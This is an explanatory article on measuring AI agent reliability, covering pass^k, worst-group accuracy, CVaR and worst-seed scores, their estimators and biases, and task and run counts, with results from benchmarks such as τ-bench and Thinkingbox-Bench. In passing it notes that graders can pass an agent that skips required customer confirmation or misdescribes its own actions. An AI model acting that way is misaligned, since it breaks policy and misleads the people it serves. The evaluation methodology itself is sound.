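# Reliability and tail metrics as benchmark targets: pass^k, worst-group accuracy, conditional value-at-risk and worst-seed reporting

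## What an average score hides, and which statistic shows it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding whether an attempt at one succeeded. Because every developer's AI system faces the same tasks and rule, anyone can compare the results, which a leaderboard ranks in a public table. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a typical benchmark for customer-service agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records in a shop's or an airline's database. A run (one attempt at one task) passes only if the database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information.

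Most leaderboards rank systems by average success, usually the chance that a system passes a task on a single attempt, averaged over tasks and written pass@1 or pass^1. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) note in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a reported gain of three points can justify adopting a new model or investing in a line of research. Developers also treat the score as a target, and if they keep choosing systems by their results on the same test set, some of the gains will vanish on fresh data.

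An average weights every result equally, so it cannot show whether failures are scattered or concentrated. A tail metric is based on the worst part of a system's results instead. The four considered here are pass^k, worst-group accuracy, conditional value-at-risk and the worst-seed score.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. In one run through a benchmark of 100 tasks, both pass about 80. Only a second run tells them apart, because A then fails on a different set of tasks while B fails on the same 20.

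Each 80% is an estimate, and it has a standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when data are limited. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show where the uncertainty comes from. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is

(τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and q is the average over tasks of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run on a task with success probability p. Agent A has τ² = 0 and q = 0.16, while Agent B has τ² = 0.16 and q = 0. With 100 tasks and one run per task, both agents' average scores have a standard error of four points. With 100 runs per task, A's standard error falls to 0.4 points, while B's stays at four.

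B's standard error does not shrink with more runs because the 100 tasks are themselves a sample, and another hundred of the same kind might contain 15 tasks that B cannot do, or 25. If the claim concerns only these 100 tasks, the τ² term drops out and B's score is exact after a single run. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish between measuring performance on the fixed benchmark and on the wider population of tasks, and warn that more runs cannot make up for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, counting repeated runs as new tasks made the standard error for the wider population about three times too small.

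### Runs, groups and seeds

Real results vary in three ways. The most familiar is variation between runs of the same task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub with automated tests to check the solutions. They used two software harnesses and two settings for each model, and ran every combination ten times. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Some spread remained even at temperature zero, which turns off the deliberate randomness in a model's output.

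Results also vary between groups of examples. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks in five domains, with 20 runs per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of its runs in retail and 8.3% in car insurance, both far from its overall average of 32.1%. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) looked for hidden unevenness in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models and grouping questions that a model treats alike. On the benchmarks where performance was most uneven, removing some questions from over-represented groups changed average accuracy by statistically significant amounts. Average accuracy on those benchmarks therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind their makers happened to include.

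The remaining source of variation is the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Different seeds give different models from the same recipe. (Papers on agents sometimes use "seed" for a repeated run of one finished model, which is run-to-run variation.) *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Some sets of results formed a single symmetric hump, some leaned to one side, and some had two peaks. When there are two peaks, the recipe tends to produce either a good model or a bad one, and few models score near the average.

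How much each source of variance matters depends on the method. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) splits the variance of reinforcement-learning results among task, configuration, training seed and evaluation episode. On tasks with continuous actions, differences between tasks accounted for about 75% of the variance in one family of methods and 24–45% in another. The paper also cautions that a small spread between seeds doesn't by itself show that a method is good, because a method that fails uniformly also varies little from seed to seed.

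### Four statistics and their questions

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Evaluators estimate it from repeated runs. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the predefined group of test examples the system handles worst, and it is noisy when groups are small. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average result over the worst share α of outcomes, for example the worst 5%. The worst-seed score is the lowest score among models trained the same way with different seeds.

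| Statistic | Question | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (pass^1) | How often does a run succeed? | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 | How often do all eight runs at a task succeed? | 17% | 80% |
| Worst-group accuracy | How good is the system on its weakest group? | 80% | 0% to 80%, depending on the groups |
| CVaR over tasks, α = 20% | How good is it on the worst fifth of tasks? | 80% | 0% |
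| Worst-seed score | How bad a model can the training recipe produce? | needs several trained models | needs several trained models |

B's worst-group accuracy depends on how the benchmark's makers drew the groups. If the 20 tasks B cannot solve all concern refunds, and refunds form their own group, the score is 0%. If those tasks are spread evenly across the groups, every group scores 80% and worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal the weakness.

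CVaR needs no groups because it sorts the outcomes themselves, but the result depends on whether those outcomes are individual runs or tasks. Over individual runs, A and B score the same because a fifth of the runs fail for each, so the worst fifth averages zero. They differ only when tasks are sorted by success probability, which has to be estimated from a limited number of runs. With eight runs per task on a large benchmark, A's measured worst fifth would be near 58% instead of the true 80%, because sorting selects the tasks on which A was unlucky.

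Suppose one training recipe, run with five seeds, gives five models that all score 80%, and another gives four that score 90% and one that scores 40%. Both recipes average 80%, but the worst-seed score is 80% for the first and 40% for the second.

### Why the rankings reverse

B scores 80% on pass^8 to A's 17%, but on the worst fifth of tasks A scores 80% and B scores 0%. Much of this reversal comes from the order of operations. pass^k takes the worst of k runs within each task and then averages over tasks, so a task that fails all eight runs lowers the score no more than a task that fails once. CVaR over tasks averages over runs first and then takes the worst tasks, and worst-group accuracy does the same with groups.

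p^k is a convex function of p, so its curve bends upwards. When k = 2, the average of p² equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p across tasks. This gives 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 for A and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 for B. For larger k, Jensen's inequality states that the average of p^k is never below the k-th power of the average p. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies this inequality to repeated runs that share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, with equality only if p never varies.

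Pass^k also cannot exceed the average, because p^k cannot exceed p, and it equals the average only if every task has a success probability of 0 or 1. With an average of 80%, pass^8 can therefore be anywhere from 17% (A) to 80% (B). In contrast, the average over the worst fifth of tasks reaches its maximum, the overall average, only when all tasks are equally likely to succeed, and it is lowest when failures are as concentrated as B's.

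Because pass^k raises each task's success probability to the kth power, the same gain in probability adds more on tasks the system already completes reliably. At k = 8, lifting one task's success probability from 90% to 100% adds 0.57 to that task's contribution to pass^8, while lifting it from zero to 10% adds a hundred-millionth. A score over the worst fifth of tasks rises only when performance on those tasks improves. Raising the success probability on some tasks without lowering it on others never lowers either statistic. The two can rank a pair of systems in opposite orders only when each system does better than the other on some tasks.

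Real agents lie between A and B. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop-computer tasks five times each. It passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, which is close to a pure B. The table compares measured pass^k with the average score raised to the power k, which is the value an agent of type A would have.

| Agent and tasks | Source | Average | k | pass^k | Average to the power k |
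|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | *cua-speedrun* | 87.2% | 5 | 84% | 50% |
| Devstral-2, software problems | Bjarnason and colleagues | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 10% |
| DeepSWE-preview, software problems | Bjarnason and colleagues | 34.4% | 5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| gpt-4o (2024), retail service | Yao and colleagues | about 61% | 8 | about 25% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | Li and colleagues | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
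| Kimi-K3, business tasks | Li and colleagues | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | 0.0015% |

Rows with different k are not comparable, but in every row the measured value is far above the one in the last column. These agents' failures cluster heavily in particular tasks, so multiplying a published average by itself greatly underestimates their reliability. The clustering also differs between agents. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on the average and by 30 on pass^20.

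Another way to place an agent between A and B is to compare pass^k with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. At k = 3, the gap would be 48 points for A and zero for B. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports gaps that often exceed 20 points for agents on web tasks.

### Choosing which failure matters

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one (A) fails at random and the other (B) always fails on the same known tasks. Which is better depends on how much harm a failure does and who can do something about it. Retrying doesn't help B with the tasks it fails, but its users can learn to give those tasks to a person. A's failures are unpredictable, so retrying is useful if its users can recognise a failure and undo it. If A has an 80% chance of success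 on every task, three independent attempts will give it at least one success on 99.2% of tasks.

Pass^k suits an agent that handles refunds without supervision, because a refund to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse and the agent has to be right every time. But if the fifth of tasks that B always fails is every request from customers who write in one language, B serves none of those customers, however high its pass^8. Worst-group accuracy or CVaR is then the better choice.

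The choice of statistic can change a published ranking. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-sol average 66.5%, 65.4% and 61.9%, but they score 50.0%, 54.6% and 57.5% on their worst domains, which reverses their order. Each worst-domain score has a standard error of about four points, so this is weak evidence that the three models really differ in this way, but a leaderboard ranked by worst domain would still have shown the reversed order.

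High consistency does not imply a high success rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on each task. A task that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, so B scores a perfect 1 and A about 0.36. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard, lists consistency and overall reliability in columns beside accuracy.

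### Measured tails and true worst cases

People often confuse three claims about a system's failures. A poor average means the system fails often. A bad tail, the only one of the three that tail metrics measure, means some of its results on the benchmark's own tasks, groups or seeds are much worse than the rest. A bad worst case means the system fails badly on some possible input, which may not be in any benchmark.

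The description of A and B doesn't show how either would respond to a customer who sets out to deceive it. Rabanser and colleagues study natural variation and incidental faults, and explicitly leave out adversarial attacks. Bjarnason and colleagues use worst-case language more loosely, calling pass^k a "pessimistic bound" and describing the gap between pass@k and pass^k as one between best-case and worst-case performance. But pass^5 bounds very little, because pass^6 is lower for any agent that sometimes fails a task it can do, and the score could be lower still on other tasks.

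Even on the benchmark's own tasks, a limited number of runs can miss rare failures. Milletarì and Kundu point out that when every run of a task passes, the usual formula gives an estimated standard error of zero, even though the true success probability may be below 1. After 20 passes in 20 runs, a true success probability of 86% is still compatible with the data at the 95% level.

Safety-critical industries aim for much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a dangerous-failure probability below one in 100,000 under SIL 4, the strictest level of an industrial safety standard. The benchmark of Li and colleagues runs each model 10,140 times. Even if a model passed every run, and the runs were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 at the same level of confidence. That is about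 30 times the SIL 4 limit, counting each run as one occasion for failure. Sampling can't establish the worst case over all inputs. A determined attacker can show that a bad input exists, but ruling out bad inputs would require a proof.

A measured tail also includes errors in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications. If a task has a wrong answer key, a correct agent can be marked as failing it every time, and the task then appears in the tail of every good system's results.

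## Computing pass^k from repeated agent runs

### τ-bench, where the metric began

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy and software tools, 15 for the shop and 13 for the airline.

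OpenAI's GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can't do both, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The benchmark's makers worded each set of instructions so that the policy allows only one correct final state of the database. Here the agent must record the return of the bottle, change nothing else, and mention 54.04 and 41.64 during the conversation.

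Grading by the final database needs no human judgement and doesn't restrict how the conversation goes. But an agent can still pass after breaking the shop's policy, for example by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

Yao and colleagues tested 12 models in 2024. OpenAI's gpt-4o had the highest average success rates, 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks, but its pass^8 on retail was just under 25%. These figures are now only of historical interest. Yao and colleagues kept pass^1 as their main metric for comparing agents and used pass^k to show how quickly the success rate falls when an agent has to succeed at the same task repeatedly. They proposed pass^k as a counterpart to pass@k, which suits code generation because a developer can generate several programs and keep one that passes the tests, whereas a customer-service agent usually gets one attempt per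 customer.

### The unbiased estimator

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Its success probability p is unknown, and the aim is to estimate p^k, the chance that k new runs would all succeed.

Take any k of the n recorded runs. If runs are independent, the chance that these k all succeeded is p^k. Scoring the selection 1 if they all succeeded and 0 otherwise therefore gives an unbiased estimate, though a very crude one. Averaging this score over every possible selection of k runs keeps the estimate unbiased and uses all the data. There are C(n,k) possible selections, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes. The estimate for the task is therefore

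C(c,k) / C(n,k) = c/n × (c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

and it is zero when c is smaller than k. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates over tasks. With k = 1 the formula gives the ordinary success rate, c/n. With k = n it gives 1 to a task that passed every run and 0 to any other, so pass^n is simply the share of tasks with a perfect record.

An unbiased estimate of pass^k requires at least k runs per task, because the expected value of any score computed from n independent runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, which cannot equal p^k for every p when n is less than k.

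### Reading the score of a single task

The estimator is unbiased, but its value for one task can be far from the truth. The table shows an example with ten runs, k = 8 and a true success probability of 80%, so the true pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. The third column gives the result of a simpler formula, the plug-in estimator (c/n)^k.

| Successes in 10 runs | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate | How often this happens when p = 80% |
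|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10.7% |
| 9 | 20% | 43.0% | 26.8% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% | 30.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 5.8% or less | 32.2% |
| Average over many repetitions | 16.8% | 28.7% | |

The unbiased estimate can take only four values, none of which is close to 16.8%. It is right on average because a few scores of 100% and 20% balance many scores near zero. Over a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the errors on individual tasks largely cancel, so the estimator works for the benchmark as a whole but is imprecise for a single task.

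Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) misread this number in *AgentWorld*, a simulation framework for testing agents. For an agent that succeeded in eight of ten runs, they correctly compute a pass^8 estimate of 2.2%, but they conclude that this is the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's success probability is 80%, that chance is 16.8%.

The 2.2% is the chance that eight runs picked at random from the ten recorded runs are all successes. This happens only if the two runs left out are the two failures, and there are 45 ways to choose which two to leave out, so the chance is 1 in 45. Each success picked also makes the next pick more likely to be a failure, because fewer recorded successes remain. New customers' runs aren't drawn from those ten, so the 2.2% doesn't apply to them.

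The table's 16.8% for eight successes assumes that p is 80%, but a real agent's p is unknown. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success probability anywhere from 44% to 97.5%, and therefore with a pass^8 from about 0.2% to 82%. Under a uniform prior on p, the probability that the next eight runs all succeed is 17%.

The distinction matters because Agarwal and colleagues also report pass^k for single combinations of a task and a simulated personality, each run 16 times. Because there are no other tasks to average over at that level, the raw count of successes is easier to interpret than pass^k.

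### Why the plug-in formula gives higher scores

The plug-in estimator replaces p with the observed success rate and computes (c/n)^k. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this corresponds to drawing k recorded runs with replacement, whereas the unbiased formula corresponds to drawing them without replacement. Drawing with replacement can count the same successful run several times, even though the repeats add no evidence that the agent can succeed again.

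The plug-in formula is biased upwards for every success probability strictly between 0 and 1 when k is at least 2. The curve p^k bends upwards, so an observed rate that happens to be too high raises the result by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. A standard approximation for the size of the bias on one task is

k(k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p) / (2n)

For n = 10, k = 8 and p = 80%, this gives 11.7 points, close to the exact 11.9 points in the table. Doubling the number of runs roughly halves the bias. Adding tasks does not change it, because the errors all tend in the same direction.

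The plug-in estimate has no bias for tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. Its bias is largest when the success probability p is near (k − 1)/k, which is 95% for k = 20. With 20 runs and k = 20, a task with p = 95% has a true pass^20 of 36%, but its plug-in estimate averages 52%. The estimate therefore inflates scores most for agents with many nearly reliable tasks and least for agents that always pass or always fail each task. As a result, it can rank one agent above another when their true pass^k is the same.

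Yao and colleagues introduced the unbiased estimator, and Agarwal and colleagues adopted it. Li, Milletarì, Kundu and colleagues use the plug-in estimator because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes, which makes models hard to distinguish on difficult tasks.

This reason is weak at k = 20. A task with 10 successes in 20 runs gets a plug-in value of about one in a million, so the plug-in doesn't distinguish models on difficult tasks either. It gives substantial credit only to tasks where nearly every run succeeds, with 36% for 19 successes and 12% for 18. An evaluator who wants partial credit for those tasks can keep the unbiased formula and report a smaller k, such as pass^5, from the same 20 runs.

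### Current results on Thinkingbox-Bench

Li and colleagues' Thinkingbox-Bench is a larger successor to τ-bench in the same style. Its 507 tasks are set at five fictional companies, including a hotel chain, a car insurer and a digital bank. The companies' policies run from 945 to 3,684 words, and a typical task takes between four and nine actions, depending on the company. As in τ-bench, a program grades the final database. For 30 tasks, a language model also checks that the agent's last message meets a requirement, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential status.

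The strict grading considerably reduces the number of runs counted as successes. Among about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended in an orderly way after the agent had changed at least one record. An evaluator who checked only for these two things would have counted those runs as successes. However, 477 of the tasks place no condition on what the agent tells the customer, so a run on these tasks can pass even if the agent misdescribes its own actions.

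Eighteen models attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 leads on both the average and pass^20. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores about 40 points lower on pass^20 than on the average. GPT-6 Astra is fifth on the average but second on pass^20. It passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time and had mixed results on the other 129. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks.

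Li and colleagues report how many tasks each model passed in all 20 runs, so these scores can be checked. Since k equals n, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is that number divided by the total of 507 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 44 tasks every time, or 8.68%, but its published pass^20 is 11.75%. The table shows the same check for the leading models and for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Average (pass@1) | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Published pass^20 | Unbiased pass^20 |
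|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 47.53% | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 30.62% | 25.25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 82 | 22.00% | 16.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 102 | 25.36% | 20.12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 46.89% | 45.56% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 17.60% | 13.41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 44 | 11.75% | 8.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 70 | 15.53% | 13.81% |

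The published figures exceed the unbiased ones by 1.3 to 5.8 points in every row but the first. As the bias formula predicts, the excess is small for GPT-6 Astra, which passed either every run or none on most tasks, and large for GPT-5.4, which had mixed results on 334 tasks.

Claude Opus 5 is the exception. Its published score equals 241/507 to two decimal places, although the plug-in formula would have raised the score for each of the 160 tasks on which it had mixed results. The published score is therefore almost certainly the unbiased value. If so, the two leaders' published scores come from different formulas, and the 0.6-point gap between them is too small. With the unbiased estimator for both, the gap is 2.0 points, or ten tasks. Standard errors are needed to judge whether ten tasks out of 507 are enough to separate the two models.

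The choice of formula also changes some ranks. In the published figures, Kimi-K3 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 is ahead of Kimi-K2.6. With the unbiased estimator, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Kimi-K3 by 70 tasks to 68, and Kimi-K2.6 leads GLM-5.1 by 16 to 14. The top five stay in the same order. If leaderboard entrants could choose their own formula, those who chose the plug-in would gain a few points, so the formula needs to appear next to the score, together with n and k.

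### Averages and unit tests in the wrong place

Raising a published average success rate to the power k doesn't give pass^k, because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, each task's success rate must be raised to that power before averaging. The error is very large when an agent's failures cluster heavily, but much milder variation between tasks also matters. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks in four length bands. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest, and for one model, GLM-4.5 Air, it fell from 94.9% to 66.7%. If a benchmark were half the shortest tasks and half the longest, and all tasks of the same length were equally hard for GLM-4.5 Air, the model's average would be 80.8%. Raising that average to the eighth power gives 18%, whereas computing pass^8 for each half and then averaging gives 35%. Tasks of the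 same length also differ in difficulty, which would widen the gap.

The average success rate raised to the power k is the chance that an agent succeeds on k tasks in a row when each is a fresh random draw from the benchmark. A shop owner would use it to estimate the chance that the next eight customers, all with different requests, will be served correctly. Pass^8 gives the chance of serving the same request correctly eight times. Agarwal and colleagues' phrase "8 users in a row" fits the power of the average better than pass^8, unless all eight users want the same thing. The power of the average adds nothing to a ranking by the average, since it always puts systems in the same order.

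Evaluators also have to decide how much weight to give each task, which affects both the overall average and pass^k. Yao and colleagues weight the two domains of τ-bench equally, which gives gpt-4o an overall average of 48.2%. Weighting all 165 tasks equally would raise it to 53.3%, because the easier retail domain has more than twice as many tasks as the other.

Graders in software benchmarks produce many pass-or-fail results from a single run, and another mistake is to count each result as a separate run. If an agent writes one patch that passes eight of a task's ten unit tests, and the task requires all ten to pass, the correct entry is n = 1 and c = 0, which gives a pass^1 of zero. Entering n = 10 and c = 8 would wrongly give a pass^1 of 80% and a pass^2 of 62%.

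The error can also overstate the reliability of an agent that succeeded. If all ten tests succeed on one patch, counting each test as a run gives a pass^8 of 100% after a single run, even if the agent would produce a working patch only half the time. To avoid this, the evaluator combines all the checks on a run into one verdict before counting runs. Li and colleagues multiply the results of the separate checks, so that one failed check makes the whole run a failure.

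Partial-credit scores need the same care. Agarwal and colleagues award part-marks for completed steps and correct database fields, so an agent that completes nine of ten steps and gets four of five fields right scores 0.85. That score measures how close one run came to success, not the probability that the agent succeeds, so raising it to the eighth power does not measure reliability.

### What independence between runs requires

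Both the unbiased estimator and the expression p^k assume that runs of a task are independent. Milletarì and Kundu state that, given the task's success probability, the result of one run provides no information about the result of another. Across a whole benchmark, runs of the same task will still resemble each other because an easy task is easy every time, but this doesn't violate the assumption.

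Data left over from one run can change the next run's chance of success. If the agent cancels an order in its first run and the second run starts from the same database, the second run may be impossible to pass. Li and colleagues therefore restore the database before every run and give each run its own session, with no shared records, stored tool results or side effects. An agent that keeps notes between conversations would need those notes reset before each run too. Pass^k is the wrong statistic for measuring learning from experience, since the success probability then changes from run to run.

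Technical faults are harder to separate from the agent's own failures. Li and colleagues retry a model request up to five times after certain server errors, and count any remaining system error as a failed run. An outage that affects several runs of the same task produces a cluster of failures that has little to do with the agent's reasoning. Spreading the runs of each task over time makes such clusters less likely.

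A shared condition of this kind can badly distort pass^k while leaving the average correct. Suppose an agent depends on an outside service, and it always completes a certain task on half of all days but succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 80%. The probability that eight runs all succeed is 16.8% if they take place on eight randomly chosen days, but 50.8% if they all take place on a single random day. An evaluator who does all the runs in one afternoon will estimate the second number. Both numbers are valid, but customers who arrive on different days experience the first.

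An evaluator can check for dependence between runs by comparing their start times and results. If runs are independent, two runs of a task that started minutes apart should have the same result no more often than two that started days apart. This check requires a record of every run's start time and result, because a total such as 16 passes in 20 runs doesn't show whether the four failures were scattered or consecutive.

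Independent runs also need a source of variation, which differs between benchmarks. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so most of the deliberate randomness came from the customer's wording. Li and colleagues used 1.0 for most agents and 0.3 for the customer. If both sides were fully deterministic, all n runs would be identical, each task would score either 0 or 100%, and pass^k would equal pass^1 for every k. The agent would look perfectly consistent, but the n runs would give no more information than one. Pass^8 scores from benchmarks with different settings are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent.

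The simulated customer also causes failures that are not the agent's fault. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 customer replies for invented or contradictory statements, and the two flagged 6.3% of them. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rate may be lower. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% when the agent was Qwen3.6-27B to 24% when it was GPT-5.2. One such reply can make a run fail, and at k = 20 a single failed run ends a task's perfect record, so invented customer statements may explain some of the perfect records GPT-5.2 lost.

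## How many tasks and runs a pass^k ranking needs

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra on Thinkingbox-Bench by 2.0 points of pass^20, or ten tasks out of 507, when both scores use the unbiased estimator. Whether that lead is meaningful depends on its standard error, which depends on whether the ranking is meant to cover only these 507 tasks or also other tasks of the same kind. The narrower ranking takes much less data to establish.

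### Errors in an average score

Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average score as (τ² + q/N) / M, where τ² is the variation between tasks, q is the run noise, N is the number of runs per task and M is the number of tasks. More runs per task reduce only the run-noise term, while more tasks reduce both terms. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the success probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and the average score of 48% had a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gives 2.5 points, which would be right for 400 different tasks attempted once each. More runs would hardly help, because with success probabilities this widely spread, 20 tasks typically leave a standard error of about 6.5 points even after a million runs.

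Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs in repeated passes through SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points from one pass to the next, with a median of 1.5. Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In one example at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged in a single phrase. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

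From these standard deviations, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many passes an evaluator needs to tell two agents apart. If σ is the standard deviation of a single pass and Δ is the true gap between the agents, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

passes. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, meaning that two equally good agents would appear to differ only 5% of the time. With σ at 1.5 points, a two-point gap takes nine passes per agent and a one-point gap takes 36. On 500 tasks, that is 4,500 and 18,000 runs per agent. For the noisiest agent in the study, a one-point gap would take 51 passes.

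These numbers account only for run noise in the average success rate, so they support claims only about the same 500 tasks. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. If the 500 tasks are a random sample from a wider population, the full standard error of a single pass is 2.1 points. Since variances add, variation between tasks must also contribute about 1.5 points. Averaging nine passes would reduce the run noise to 0.5 points but would not reduce the variation between tasks.

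### Why pass^k is noisier

The selections of k runs behind the unbiased estimate of pass^k overlap, and Milletarì and Kundu derive the estimate's exact variance for one task by comparing these selections in pairs. Two selections with no run in common are independent. If they share r runs, they contain 2k − r different runs between them, so the probability that both consist entirely of successes is p^(2k − r). For independent selections it would be p^(2k). The variance is the average of this difference over all pairs of selections, including each selection paired with itself:

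Variance = sum over r from 1 to k of w(r) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

Here w(r) is the chance that two randomly chosen selections share exactly r runs. Milletarì and Kundu note that two anonymous ICLR 2027 submissions, *Are agent reliability rankings real?* and *Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts*, also analyse the uncertainty of pass^k.

Ten runs give 45 possible selections of eight, but any two selections share at least six runs, so all 45 together provide little more information than one. If each run has an 80% chance of success, averaging over all 45 reduces the variance of a task's pass^8 estimate only from 0.140 to 0.090.

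Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and an agent has an 80% chance of success on each. Its true pass^1 is 80% and its true pass^8 is 16.8%. The table shows the standard errors, which come entirely from random variation between runs because all the tasks are equally hard.

| Runs per task | Standard error of pass^1 | Standard error of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 4.2 points |
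| 20 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |

With 10 runs per task, the standard error of pass^8 is a quarter of the score. Doubling the runs to 20 cuts this error by 41%, compared with 29% for pass^1, because sets of eight runs overlap much less when drawn from 20 runs than from 10.

The table makes pass^8 look worse than it is, because pass^8 also responds more strongly to improvement. If every task's success probability rises from 80% to 81%, pass^8 rises by about 1.7 points. After accounting for this larger response, an evaluator with ten runs per task needs about twice as many tasks to detect such a small, uniform improvement with pass^8 as with pass^1.

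For a claim about other tasks, the standard error must also include the variation of p^k between tasks. An evaluator can estimate the total squared standard error by dividing the variance of the per-task pass^k estimates by the number of tasks, M. If n equals k, every task scores 0 or 1, and this gives approximately P(1 − P)/M, where P is the benchmark's pass^k.

The best way to divide a fixed budget between tasks and runs depends on how much the tasks differ. The next table gives the standard error of pass^8 over the wider population for three ways to divide 1,000 runs among tasks.

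| Tasks and runs per task | Every task at 80% | Success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 tasks, 8 runs | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs | 3.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 50 tasks, 20 runs | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Adding runs per task improves a pass^k ranking more than adding tasks when all tasks are equally hard, but adding tasks helps more when difficulty varies widely. Real agents' failures cluster heavily in particular tasks, so most evaluators should run each task k times or slightly more and use the remaining runs on new tasks. This assumes that new tasks take no effort to write. If a benchmark's set of tasks is fixed, evaluators can only add runs.

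### Comparing two agents task by task

A task that is hard for one agent tends to be hard for another, so when two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the variation in their results across tasks is shared. Comparing the results task by task removes this shared variation.

Milletarì and Kundu compare the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful runs. On 104 booking tasks, its average success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The success rate rose on 62 tasks, fell on 24 and stayed the same on 18. If the training had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons. If the results were instead treated as two unrelated samples, the 9.3-point gap would have a standard error of 4.8 points and would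 fall just short of significance.

McNemar's test applies the same reasoning to pass^k. It counts the tasks on which only one of two agents has a perfect record. If "gained" is the number of such tasks in one agent's favour and "lost" the number in the other's, the test statistic is

(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Tasks on which the agents agree don't enter the formula. Both agents need the same number of runs per task, since a perfect record is harder to keep over 20 runs than over ten.

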